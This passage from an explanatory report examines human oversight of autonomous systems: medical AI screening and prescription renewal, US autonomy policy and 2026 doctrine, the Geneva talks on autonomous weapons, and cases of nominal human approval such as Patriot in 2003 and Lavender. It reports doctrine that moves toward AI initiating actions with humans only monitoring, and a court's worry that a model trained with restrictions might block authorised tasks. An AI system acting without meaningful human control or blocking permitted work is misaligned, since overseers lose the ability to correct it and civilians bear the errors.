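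Defenders can reply that doctors also vary, by more than these figures, and that a hospital can test software on its own patients but rarely tests its doctors this way. ChestLink, for example, has a trial run on a hospital's past X-rays. Such a test answers the objection when the software is installed, but the hospital would have to repeat the test as patients, cameras and software versions change.

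### Findings nobody asked for

A specialist looking for one disease may notice another. In the eye trial, the device gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can signal macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the first group had glaucoma. They add that there is little evidence that screening for these diseases helps, unlike screening for retinopathy.

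Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, notes in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients renewing a prescription in person may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's software does ask about new symptoms, perhaps more consistently than a busy doctor would. But it can't take a patient's blood pressure before renewing the blood pressure drug lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper also found no public evidence that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and it points out that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

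Doctronic's best answer is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the software often replaces a signature rather than an examination. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. That limit preserves more incidental findings than a doctor's review of the AI's answers would, because the reviewing doctor doesn't see the patient either.

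### Access as an excuse

Supporters of autonomous systems usually compare them with the alternative of receiving no care. Critics worry that this comparison can justify almost any system, and that poorer and rural patients will get software while other patients see doctors.

As a rough comparison for the eye test, suppose that 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy. If half of them see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 88 people get a diagnosis. If family doctors instead test 90% of them with the device, at 87% sensitivity, 188 get a positive result, or 147 at the lowest Dutch figure of 68%. But a positive result helps only those who then see a specialist. If only half do, the numbers fall to 94 and 73, and most or all of the gain over 88 disappears. People who know that they probably have the disease may be more willing to see a specialist, but a clinic should count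 how many do.

The access argument is weaker for prescription renewals, because everyone who uses the service has already had a prescription from a clinician. Still, many Utahns wait a long time for an appointment, and all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Data on where users live and whether they had gone without their medicine could show whether the pilot helps these people. About three months after launch, the state acknowledged in its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of benefit to the later phases.

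## Rules on human judgment over the use of force

The European Union left military AI out of its AI Act because it considered the law of war a better framework for lethal force. The main rules on attacks, which states wrote in 1977, do not expressly require a person to approve each strike, and lawyers disagree about whether they imply such a requirement.

### What an attacker has to judge

The rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic duties as customary law that binds every state.

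Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats. The duty of *distinction* allows her to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The store is a lawful target while the enemy keeps ammunition there, but stops being one if the enemy leaves and refugees move in. *Proportionality* forbids the attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. The duty to take *precautions* requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose a weapon and a time that reduce the danger to the families next door, to warn them if she can, and to call off the attack if she learns she was wrong.

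Lawyers usually treat these judgments as a person's to make, partly because the protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which has always meant commanders and their staff. Another reason is proportionality. Software can estimate how many people will be in the flats at 3 a.m., but no treaty sets the number of deaths that destroying an ammunition store would justify, so someone has to weigh these unlike things and be able to defend the answer.

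This leaves open when the commander has to judge. A commander who fires an ordinary missile also decides before it hits, but an autonomous weapon can lengthen the time between her judgment and the strike. If a drone searches a square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes, she knows roughly what it will find. If it circles a town for twelve hours, schools may open and soldiers may surrender after she has decided. Limits on time and area can therefore matter as much as whether anyone approves the final shot.

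The US military's law-of-war manual holds that the law of war binds people, not weapons. On that view, a weapon needn't be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, as long as the person who launches it can still use it lawfully.

### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive better known as 3000.09, sets out American policy. It replaced a 2012 version. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. The Pentagon can approve a weapon that an operator only supervises, or one that nobody can stop after launch.

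Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity. The vagueness has a purpose, since a rule requiring approval of every shot would forbid systems that intercept rockets, while a planner with two days to study a building can easily wait for a signature. But it also lets the Pentagon decide for itself what is appropriate, and makes it hard for outsiders to show that it decided wrongly.

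The directive's firmest requirement is a review by senior officials, which applies to some weapons and not others:

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous**, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose | Operator | No |
| **Supervised defence** of a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, aimed at equipment | Weapon; an operator can stop it | No |
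| **Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, such as jamming its electronics | Weapon | No |
| **Other autonomous weapons**, such as a drone that hunts for tanks, or any that select people | Weapon | Yes, before development and again before use |

The line between the first row and the last depends on how precisely the operator has chosen the targets. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if she selects a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if she tells it to attack any tank of a certain model. The AMRAAM missile, which guides itself over the last stretch, would normally count as semi-autonomous if the pilot launches it so that its radar will probably find only the chosen aircraft.

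Three senior officials carry out each review. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it takes account of the risk to people who aren't targets, and that lawyers have examined it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. The review gives humans oversight of the weapon as a product but little oversight of any particular shot, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

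### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how its forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the text, but Bloomberg News saw it. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from today's systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human's role would change from approving actions to stopping them. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would leave nobody in or on the loop for a given attack.

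The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the chapter is about the future. But the chapter already has some effect, since doctrine shapes what officers train for and what the services buy. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

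In early June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive annually after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" but doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition, and perhaps so would someone who only reviews strikes after they happen.

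The 90 days ran out in early September. No new directive had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of reporting by the Washington Post. The 2023 directive remains in force until the Pentagon issues a new one.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum as a turn towards caution because it requires rigorous testing of military AI and bans its use for unlawful surveillance. That is fair on testing, but policy on autonomy seems to be moving in a different direction. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a proposal, though the office that will plan it is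 already at work.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was supplying its AI model Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks when the company and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive argued that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. But he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, offered to help make them more reliable, and didn't object to the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine.

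The Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". In March it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that AP describes as meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The label lets the government bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court found in August that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",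 as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Since the company trains restrictions into its model, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the military considered authorised. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

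Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are a good idea. The Pentagon has a point that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight, and a ban in one supplier's contract does little if a competitor will sign without it. But a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in some use normally has a duty to say so, and Amodei's main objection was about reliability. The phrase "any lawful use" excludes little, because no American law specifically forbids fully autonomous weapons. Once officials had approved one, the only firm prohibition left would have been a clause in a software contract. The June memorandum rules out such clauses by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy.

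### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want more than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many have called for *meaningful human control* since about 2013, when the British group Article 36 took up the phrase. Under this proposed standard, people must understand and direct a weapon's use of force, not just nominally approve it. The standard clearly excludes an officer who clicks "approve" on every target, but diplomats have never agreed on what else it excludes.

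In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that she is morally responsible for its effects.

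Suppose a drone circles an area and dives on any air-defence radar it detects, and one radar stands in a hospital car park. The commander has an excellent reason not to attack it, but the drone fails the tracking condition because it senses only the radar's signal and cannot respond to the hospital. She could fix this by sending the drone out for only half an hour, over an area her staff have just checked, or the maker could add a camera and software that can call off the dive.

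Suppose the engineers understand the drone, including its blind spot, but know nothing about the mission. The commander knows the mission, but nobody has told her about the blind spot. Although many people took part, no single person has the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve the strike. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea might meet both while firing automatically. An analyst who approves fifty targets an hour from one-line summaries is in the loop, but the attacks hardly respond to her reasons, because she never sees the facts she would need to form them. The account also applies to cars. Uber hadn't programmed its test car to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the car could not respond properly to the strongest reason to slow down, which was the pedestrian ahead.

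The difficulty is deciding which reasons count as "moral reasons that matter", since a weapon might follow the wishes of a commander who cares nothing for civilians. The law of war supplies some of them. Tracking is also a matter of degree, because no weapon responds to every relevant fact, and the account doesn't specify how much is enough. The account is more useful to an engineer looking for blind spots than to a diplomat who needs a limit that states can check.

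### Who wants what

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has asked since 2021 for binding rules that avoid the phrase's vagueness. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present and require that a person can supervise them and step in. Before the Geneva conference in November, the Red Cross wanted such rules agreed within a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also seeks new international law to ensure human control over force.

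The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that the important thing is for a weapon to carry out the commander's intention, and that more automation can sometimes achieve this better than manual control. It has its own national policy and favours optional guidelines internationally. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control. The United Kingdom says that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean real-time supervision or only setting the weapon's limits beforehand. It has said it does not intend to build fully autonomous weapons, but it doesn't want a treaty against them.

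### Geneva, November 2026

Supporters of these positions met at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, so campaigners hoped the convention could do the same for autonomous weapons. But its decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them.

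A group of experts had spent years preparing a text, and its last session, which ended on 4 September, went badly for the treaty's supporters. RTVI reports that in about 15 hours American and Russian diplomats removed the requirements that such weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to consider ethics, and a provision that a person must check AI-selected targets before a strike. A two-tier approach survived. According to heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, Germany describes it as a ban on weapons wholly beyond human control and regulation of the others. The ban alone would restrict armies little, because someone always launches the weapon and no general wants one that nobody can direct. Nearly all the limits on armies would therefore have to come from the regulation.

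At the conference itself most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that backed a new protocol or were ready to. (China's support costs it less than it seems to. In a 2022 paper it counted an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch.)

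Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and resisted negotiations throughout. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports the view of two EU diplomats that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Accounts of France's and Germany's positions differ. The Guardian lists both as opponents, but France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany told heise online that it would join negotiations on a binding protocol if everyone agreed to them, and would accept something weaker if not.

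Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was cut back overnight. The word "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three Russia's objections had removed both "negotiate" and the prohibitions.

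On Saturday 21 November, the states instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law and to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni, one of the diplomats who brokered the compromise, called it a significant success, pointing to the two-year limit. But the deadline only requires the states to finish their talks, and because consensus still applies, Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

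### Where states have affirmed control

Governments that won't accept a rule on human control of drones have declared one for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a month later the US Congress made it national policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia joined neither international statement.

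The difference arises because a nuclear launch is extremely rare, so a person can give the decision full attention. A mistaken launch could also kill millions, so the burden of a human check is tiny by comparison. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. He had minutes rather than a second to decide, and he had reason to doubt the warning because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds.

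These commitments are weaker than they sound because they are declarations with no inspections or penalties. Human control over the decision also does not prevent AI from producing the warning that leads to it. The commitments can also be withdrawn quietly. President Trump's June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, which had prohibited removing the human in the loop from nuclear decisions. The policy that Congress wrote into law remains, and the new memorandum's classified annex may contain an equivalent rule.

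### Speed, precision and the enemy

Opponents of a binding rule argue first that human judgment takes too long. This is true when intercepting an incoming rocket, but hardly anyone proposes to forbid automated interception. In a planned attack, armies create part of the time pressure themselves. If both sides drop their checks to act faster, neither gains an advantage, and both are left without the checks. A rule that binds both sides is a standard remedy for that kind of race.

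Jamming is a better argument for autonomy. If the enemy cuts an operator's connection to her drone, she can't approve a strike, and under a strict rule the drone doesn't attack. As a compromise, a treaty could allow a drone that has lost contact to finish an attack on the particular vehicle its operator selected, but forbid it to choose another vehicle by itself. Directive 3000.09 would treat the permitted attack as semi-autonomous.

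The White House memorandum also expects AI to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Precision saves civilians when the target is right, because a smaller warhead is then enough, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice of target. If the software picks the wrong building in 10 attacks out of 100, missiles that hit what they aim at 90% of the time destroy 9 wrong buildings, and missiles that hit 99% of the time destroy about 10. A reviewer who corrected 60% of the software's mistakes would reduce the number to about 4.

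A stronger version is that machines may come to choose better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot needn't fire first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. If armies could show this, the case for human approval of each shot would rest mainly on whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill. Nobody has yet published error rates from real battles that would settle whether machines choose better, and enemies try to deceive the software in ways that tests may not include.

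The memorandum's complaint that rivals use autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" is a reason to build defences against them and a serious objection to a treaty that only some states sign. It doesn't loosen an attacker's duties to civilians, which apply whatever the enemy does. Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the Geneva forum, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch notes that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The United States and Russia joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

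Compliance would also be hard to verify. A landmine is a visible object, but a software update can turn a drone that waits for human approval into one that doesn't, and the wreckage may look the same either way. Investigators would need the drone's records, which a government at war has strong reasons to withhold.

Even so, a policy that a government sets for itself is a weak safeguard. A president can order a new one, officials can waive it, and it depends on staff to apply it. For a report published in October 2026, congressional auditors asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets, about the department's guidelines for responsible AI. These guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09 and less formal. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system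 after its release, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). As of February, the office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse some of these gaps.

Limits on targets, time and area would probably be more workable than a rule requiring a person to approve every shot, because the Pentagon already requires its weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. The Red Cross and the Pentagon are closer on these limits than the dispute in Geneva suggests, but they remain far apart on weapons that target people. The Red Cross would ban such weapons, while the Pentagon's directive would require a senior review.

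## How human approval of targets works in practice

A person who approves a target usually sees only the end of a long process, so the number of mistakes she can prevent depends partly on the earlier steps.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films what may be a rocket launcher under trees beside a farm. A planned strike on it typically goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
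|---|---|---|
| **1. Search** | Drones, radar and phone intercepts collect data | Choose where to look, and for what |
| **2. Detection** | Software marks the object as a likely launcher, with a confidence score | Set the minimum score |
| **3. Identification** | An analyst compares it with other intelligence | Reject it, or ask for another look |
| **4. Planning** | Staff estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon and a time | Change the plan, or drop the target |
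| **5. Approval** | A commander decides | Refuse |
| **6. Attack** | A crew launches the weapon | Call it off if something has changed |
| **7. Review** | Analysts study what the weapon hit | Correct the earlier steps for next time |

If nobody looked at the farm after dark, the commander's summary at step 5 won't include the family asleep inside. The minimum score at step 2 may matter more than any single approval, because it determines how many doubtful targets reach the analysts.

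### Three arrangements compared

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 km in under seven seconds, which is too little time for a person to sensibly approve each burst. The crew mainly decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and the danger is that it will then fire at something else that resembles a missile. In 1991 the Phalanx on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy strips that the battleship *Missouri* had launched, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

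A decision-support system combines intelligence from many sources and lists possible targets, but it can't fire. Because there is no incoming missile to intercept, the time for each approval depends on the command using the system.

In a third arrangement, a drone operator selects a vehicle on her screen and the drone locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone keeps steering towards the vehicle.

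| | Phalanx | Target list | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person decides** | When to switch to automatic | Whether to strike each target | Which vehicle to attack |
| **If she does nothing** | The gun fires | No strike | The drone hits the vehicle |
| **Time to step in** | Seconds | As long as the command allows | None once the link fails |
| **Her position** | On the loop for each burst | In the loop for each target | In the loop for the choice, out of it for the final approach |
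| **Typical mistake** | Firing at something friendly | Striking the wrong person or building | Hitting a bystander who has just arrived |

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives a reason to have a person approve each shot, even if that person is poor at spotting the first mistake. If a drone that needs approval hits the wrong radar, its operator can refuse the next shot, but a fully autonomous drone can keep firing until it runs out of missiles. Every copy of the drone may also share the same flaw, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Approving each shot limits the damage only if somebody quickly finds out what the first shot hit.

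### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of studying its crews as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the Army's research laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

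During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal, had failed, probably without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired on the aircraft.

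Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person was in the loop. But that person had little information to check the machine against. The crew lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

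Hawley writes that commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April Patriot showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the missile hit a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, the missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the aircraft instead. The commanders' safeguard depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the system was in.

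Investigators blamed the crews' training more than the crews. The British inquiry found that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation into the Tornado shootdown found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Scharre quotes an internal Army investigation that criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

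The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, explained that this trust in a largely automatic procedure made sense against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. With 900 incoming missiles, the same four false alarms would have made up less than half a percent of all alarms. A crew's trust in an alarm should therefore depend on how many friendly aircraft there are relative to missiles, as well as on the software's accuracy.

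The board recommended more operator control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that advised crews to run the system manually. The Air Force went further and stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. The rule in effect took Patriot out of use, though luckily no more missiles came.

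The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question it. Hawley remained doubtful, because training was hardly longer than before and crews moved on before they became proficient. He describes an automated system with a badly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", even if a person is at the controls.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known account of approval from a list is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI targeting tools. They described a program, also called Lavender, that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The program reportedly learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, phone data and social connections, then scored almost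 everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 (Meyer, 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*).

According to Abraham's sources, officers in the first weeks of the war could adopt Lavender's list without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the marks were errors. Common Dreams quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He added that permission to bomb was still subject to a check on civilian harm, so the 20 seconds covered only the identification of the target. Meyer reports, however, that the army was willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

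The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement and denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess civilian harm for each strike.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender was, but less on what officers did with it, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The army's statement doesn't include figures on how many names analysts rejected, which would help to settle what officers did in practice.

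Outside assessments differ. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports of strike decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Citing later journalism, they attribute Lavender's results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the most important human decision came at step 2, when someone chose the minimum score.

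The table shows what each pace would mean for one officer who did nothing else for an eight-hour shift.

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| **Approvals in an hour** | 180 | 6 |
| **Approvals in a shift** | 1,440 | 48 |
| **Errors among them, if 10% are wrong** | 144 | About 5 |
| **Shifts needed for 37,000 names** | About 26 | About 771 |

The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, far fewer than the 1,440 he could have reviewed in an eight-hour shift at 20 seconds each. Reviewing 48 targets would have taken him 16 minutes at that speed, or the full shift at ten minutes each. Twenty officers working at the slower pace could have reviewed all 37,000 names in under six weeks. If his account is right, a shortage of officers is a poor explanation for the speed of the reviews.

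A longer check would also have to cover more than the target's sex. Confirming that the target is a man can catch a phone that now belongs to a woman, but not one that a militant has given to his son or brother, a mistake the officer himself described. If ten minutes reviewing the original intelligence caught 60% of the errors, an officer would stop about three of the five in each shift, whereas ten minutes rereading Lavender's score would probably stop none.

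### Experiments on trust

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

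People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. This suggests that a short course on AI could be worse than none if it moves people from suspicion to overconfidence, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

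Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair test because the personnel who identify aircraft are relatively junior and nothing suggests that they would do it differently from ordinary adults. This argument is questionable because the Army had spent months teaching Patriot crews to trust their system.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Military education may be the reason, although the researchers say they can't prove it. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45% volunteered. They earned a small course credit for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. They were also still in training and may never have fired at anything.

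Too little trust can kill as well. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. *Machine Failing* uses the same disaster as a case of flawed software development, so researchers don't agree on how far to blame the crew. (*Machine Failing* (2024) also covers the Patriot shootdowns.)

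Fewer tests have used serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about using it, but surveys don't show how they would act when working with it. The closest thing to a realistic test is Hawley's observation of Patriot crews during trials of new software. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when the trial departed from the script, though he doesn't report how often.

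Public evidence on how people approve targets is much weaker than the evidence on cars or medicine. Investigators can reconstruct car crashes from the vehicle's own data, and medical researchers have run large randomised trials. The evidence on target approval consists of inquiries into a few shootdowns, accounts from unnamed officers that their army disputes, and experiments on civilians and cadets. No army has published how often its reviewers reject targets proposed by software, or how often those rejections were correct.

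### Pressure towards less review

Software can save time without leaving people less time to judge. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven, an American system that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Before 2026, an Army corps using it with about 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If Maven mainly replaced the work of gathering and passing on information, the commander could have as long to decide as before.

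Speed is also why militaries want these systems. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. This describes the campaign as a whole, so it doesn't establish what part Maven played in any particular strike.

In Ukraine, the pressure comes from jamming. Both sides cut the radio links of each other's drones, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to hit. The loss of control can be as brief as the 18 seconds or so that a drone flying at 100 km/h needs to cover the last 500 metres to its target. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either. At the other extreme, Scharre cites the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle for over two and a half hours, about 500 times as long, looking for radars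 to attack.

Jamming could push armies from drones whose operators select the target towards drones that choose their own. If the enemy can cut the link 10 km from the front, the operator may have no vehicle on her screen to select, and the drone has to find one itself. But choosing its own target is only one way for a drone to survive jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control until impact but limits their range.

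The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could increase the pressure by adding to the number of unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying the enemy's weapons with cheaper ones. The National Law Review adds that the Army plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 financial year.

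Directive 3000.09 still applies, but large numbers of cheap drones leave less time for each approval. If one operator launches 50 drones and they all find targets within ten minutes, she has 12 seconds for each, less than the Israeli officer said he took. She could launch fewer at once, which is slower, or share the approvals with colleagues, which takes more staff. Letting the drones attack without approval would require neither more time nor more staff.

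The command might also improve oversight. Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot operators on before they became experts. The November memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields, and such career fields could keep people in these jobs longer. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command the authority to run its own operational tests, which could include planted false targets.

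## Oversight of recommender systems

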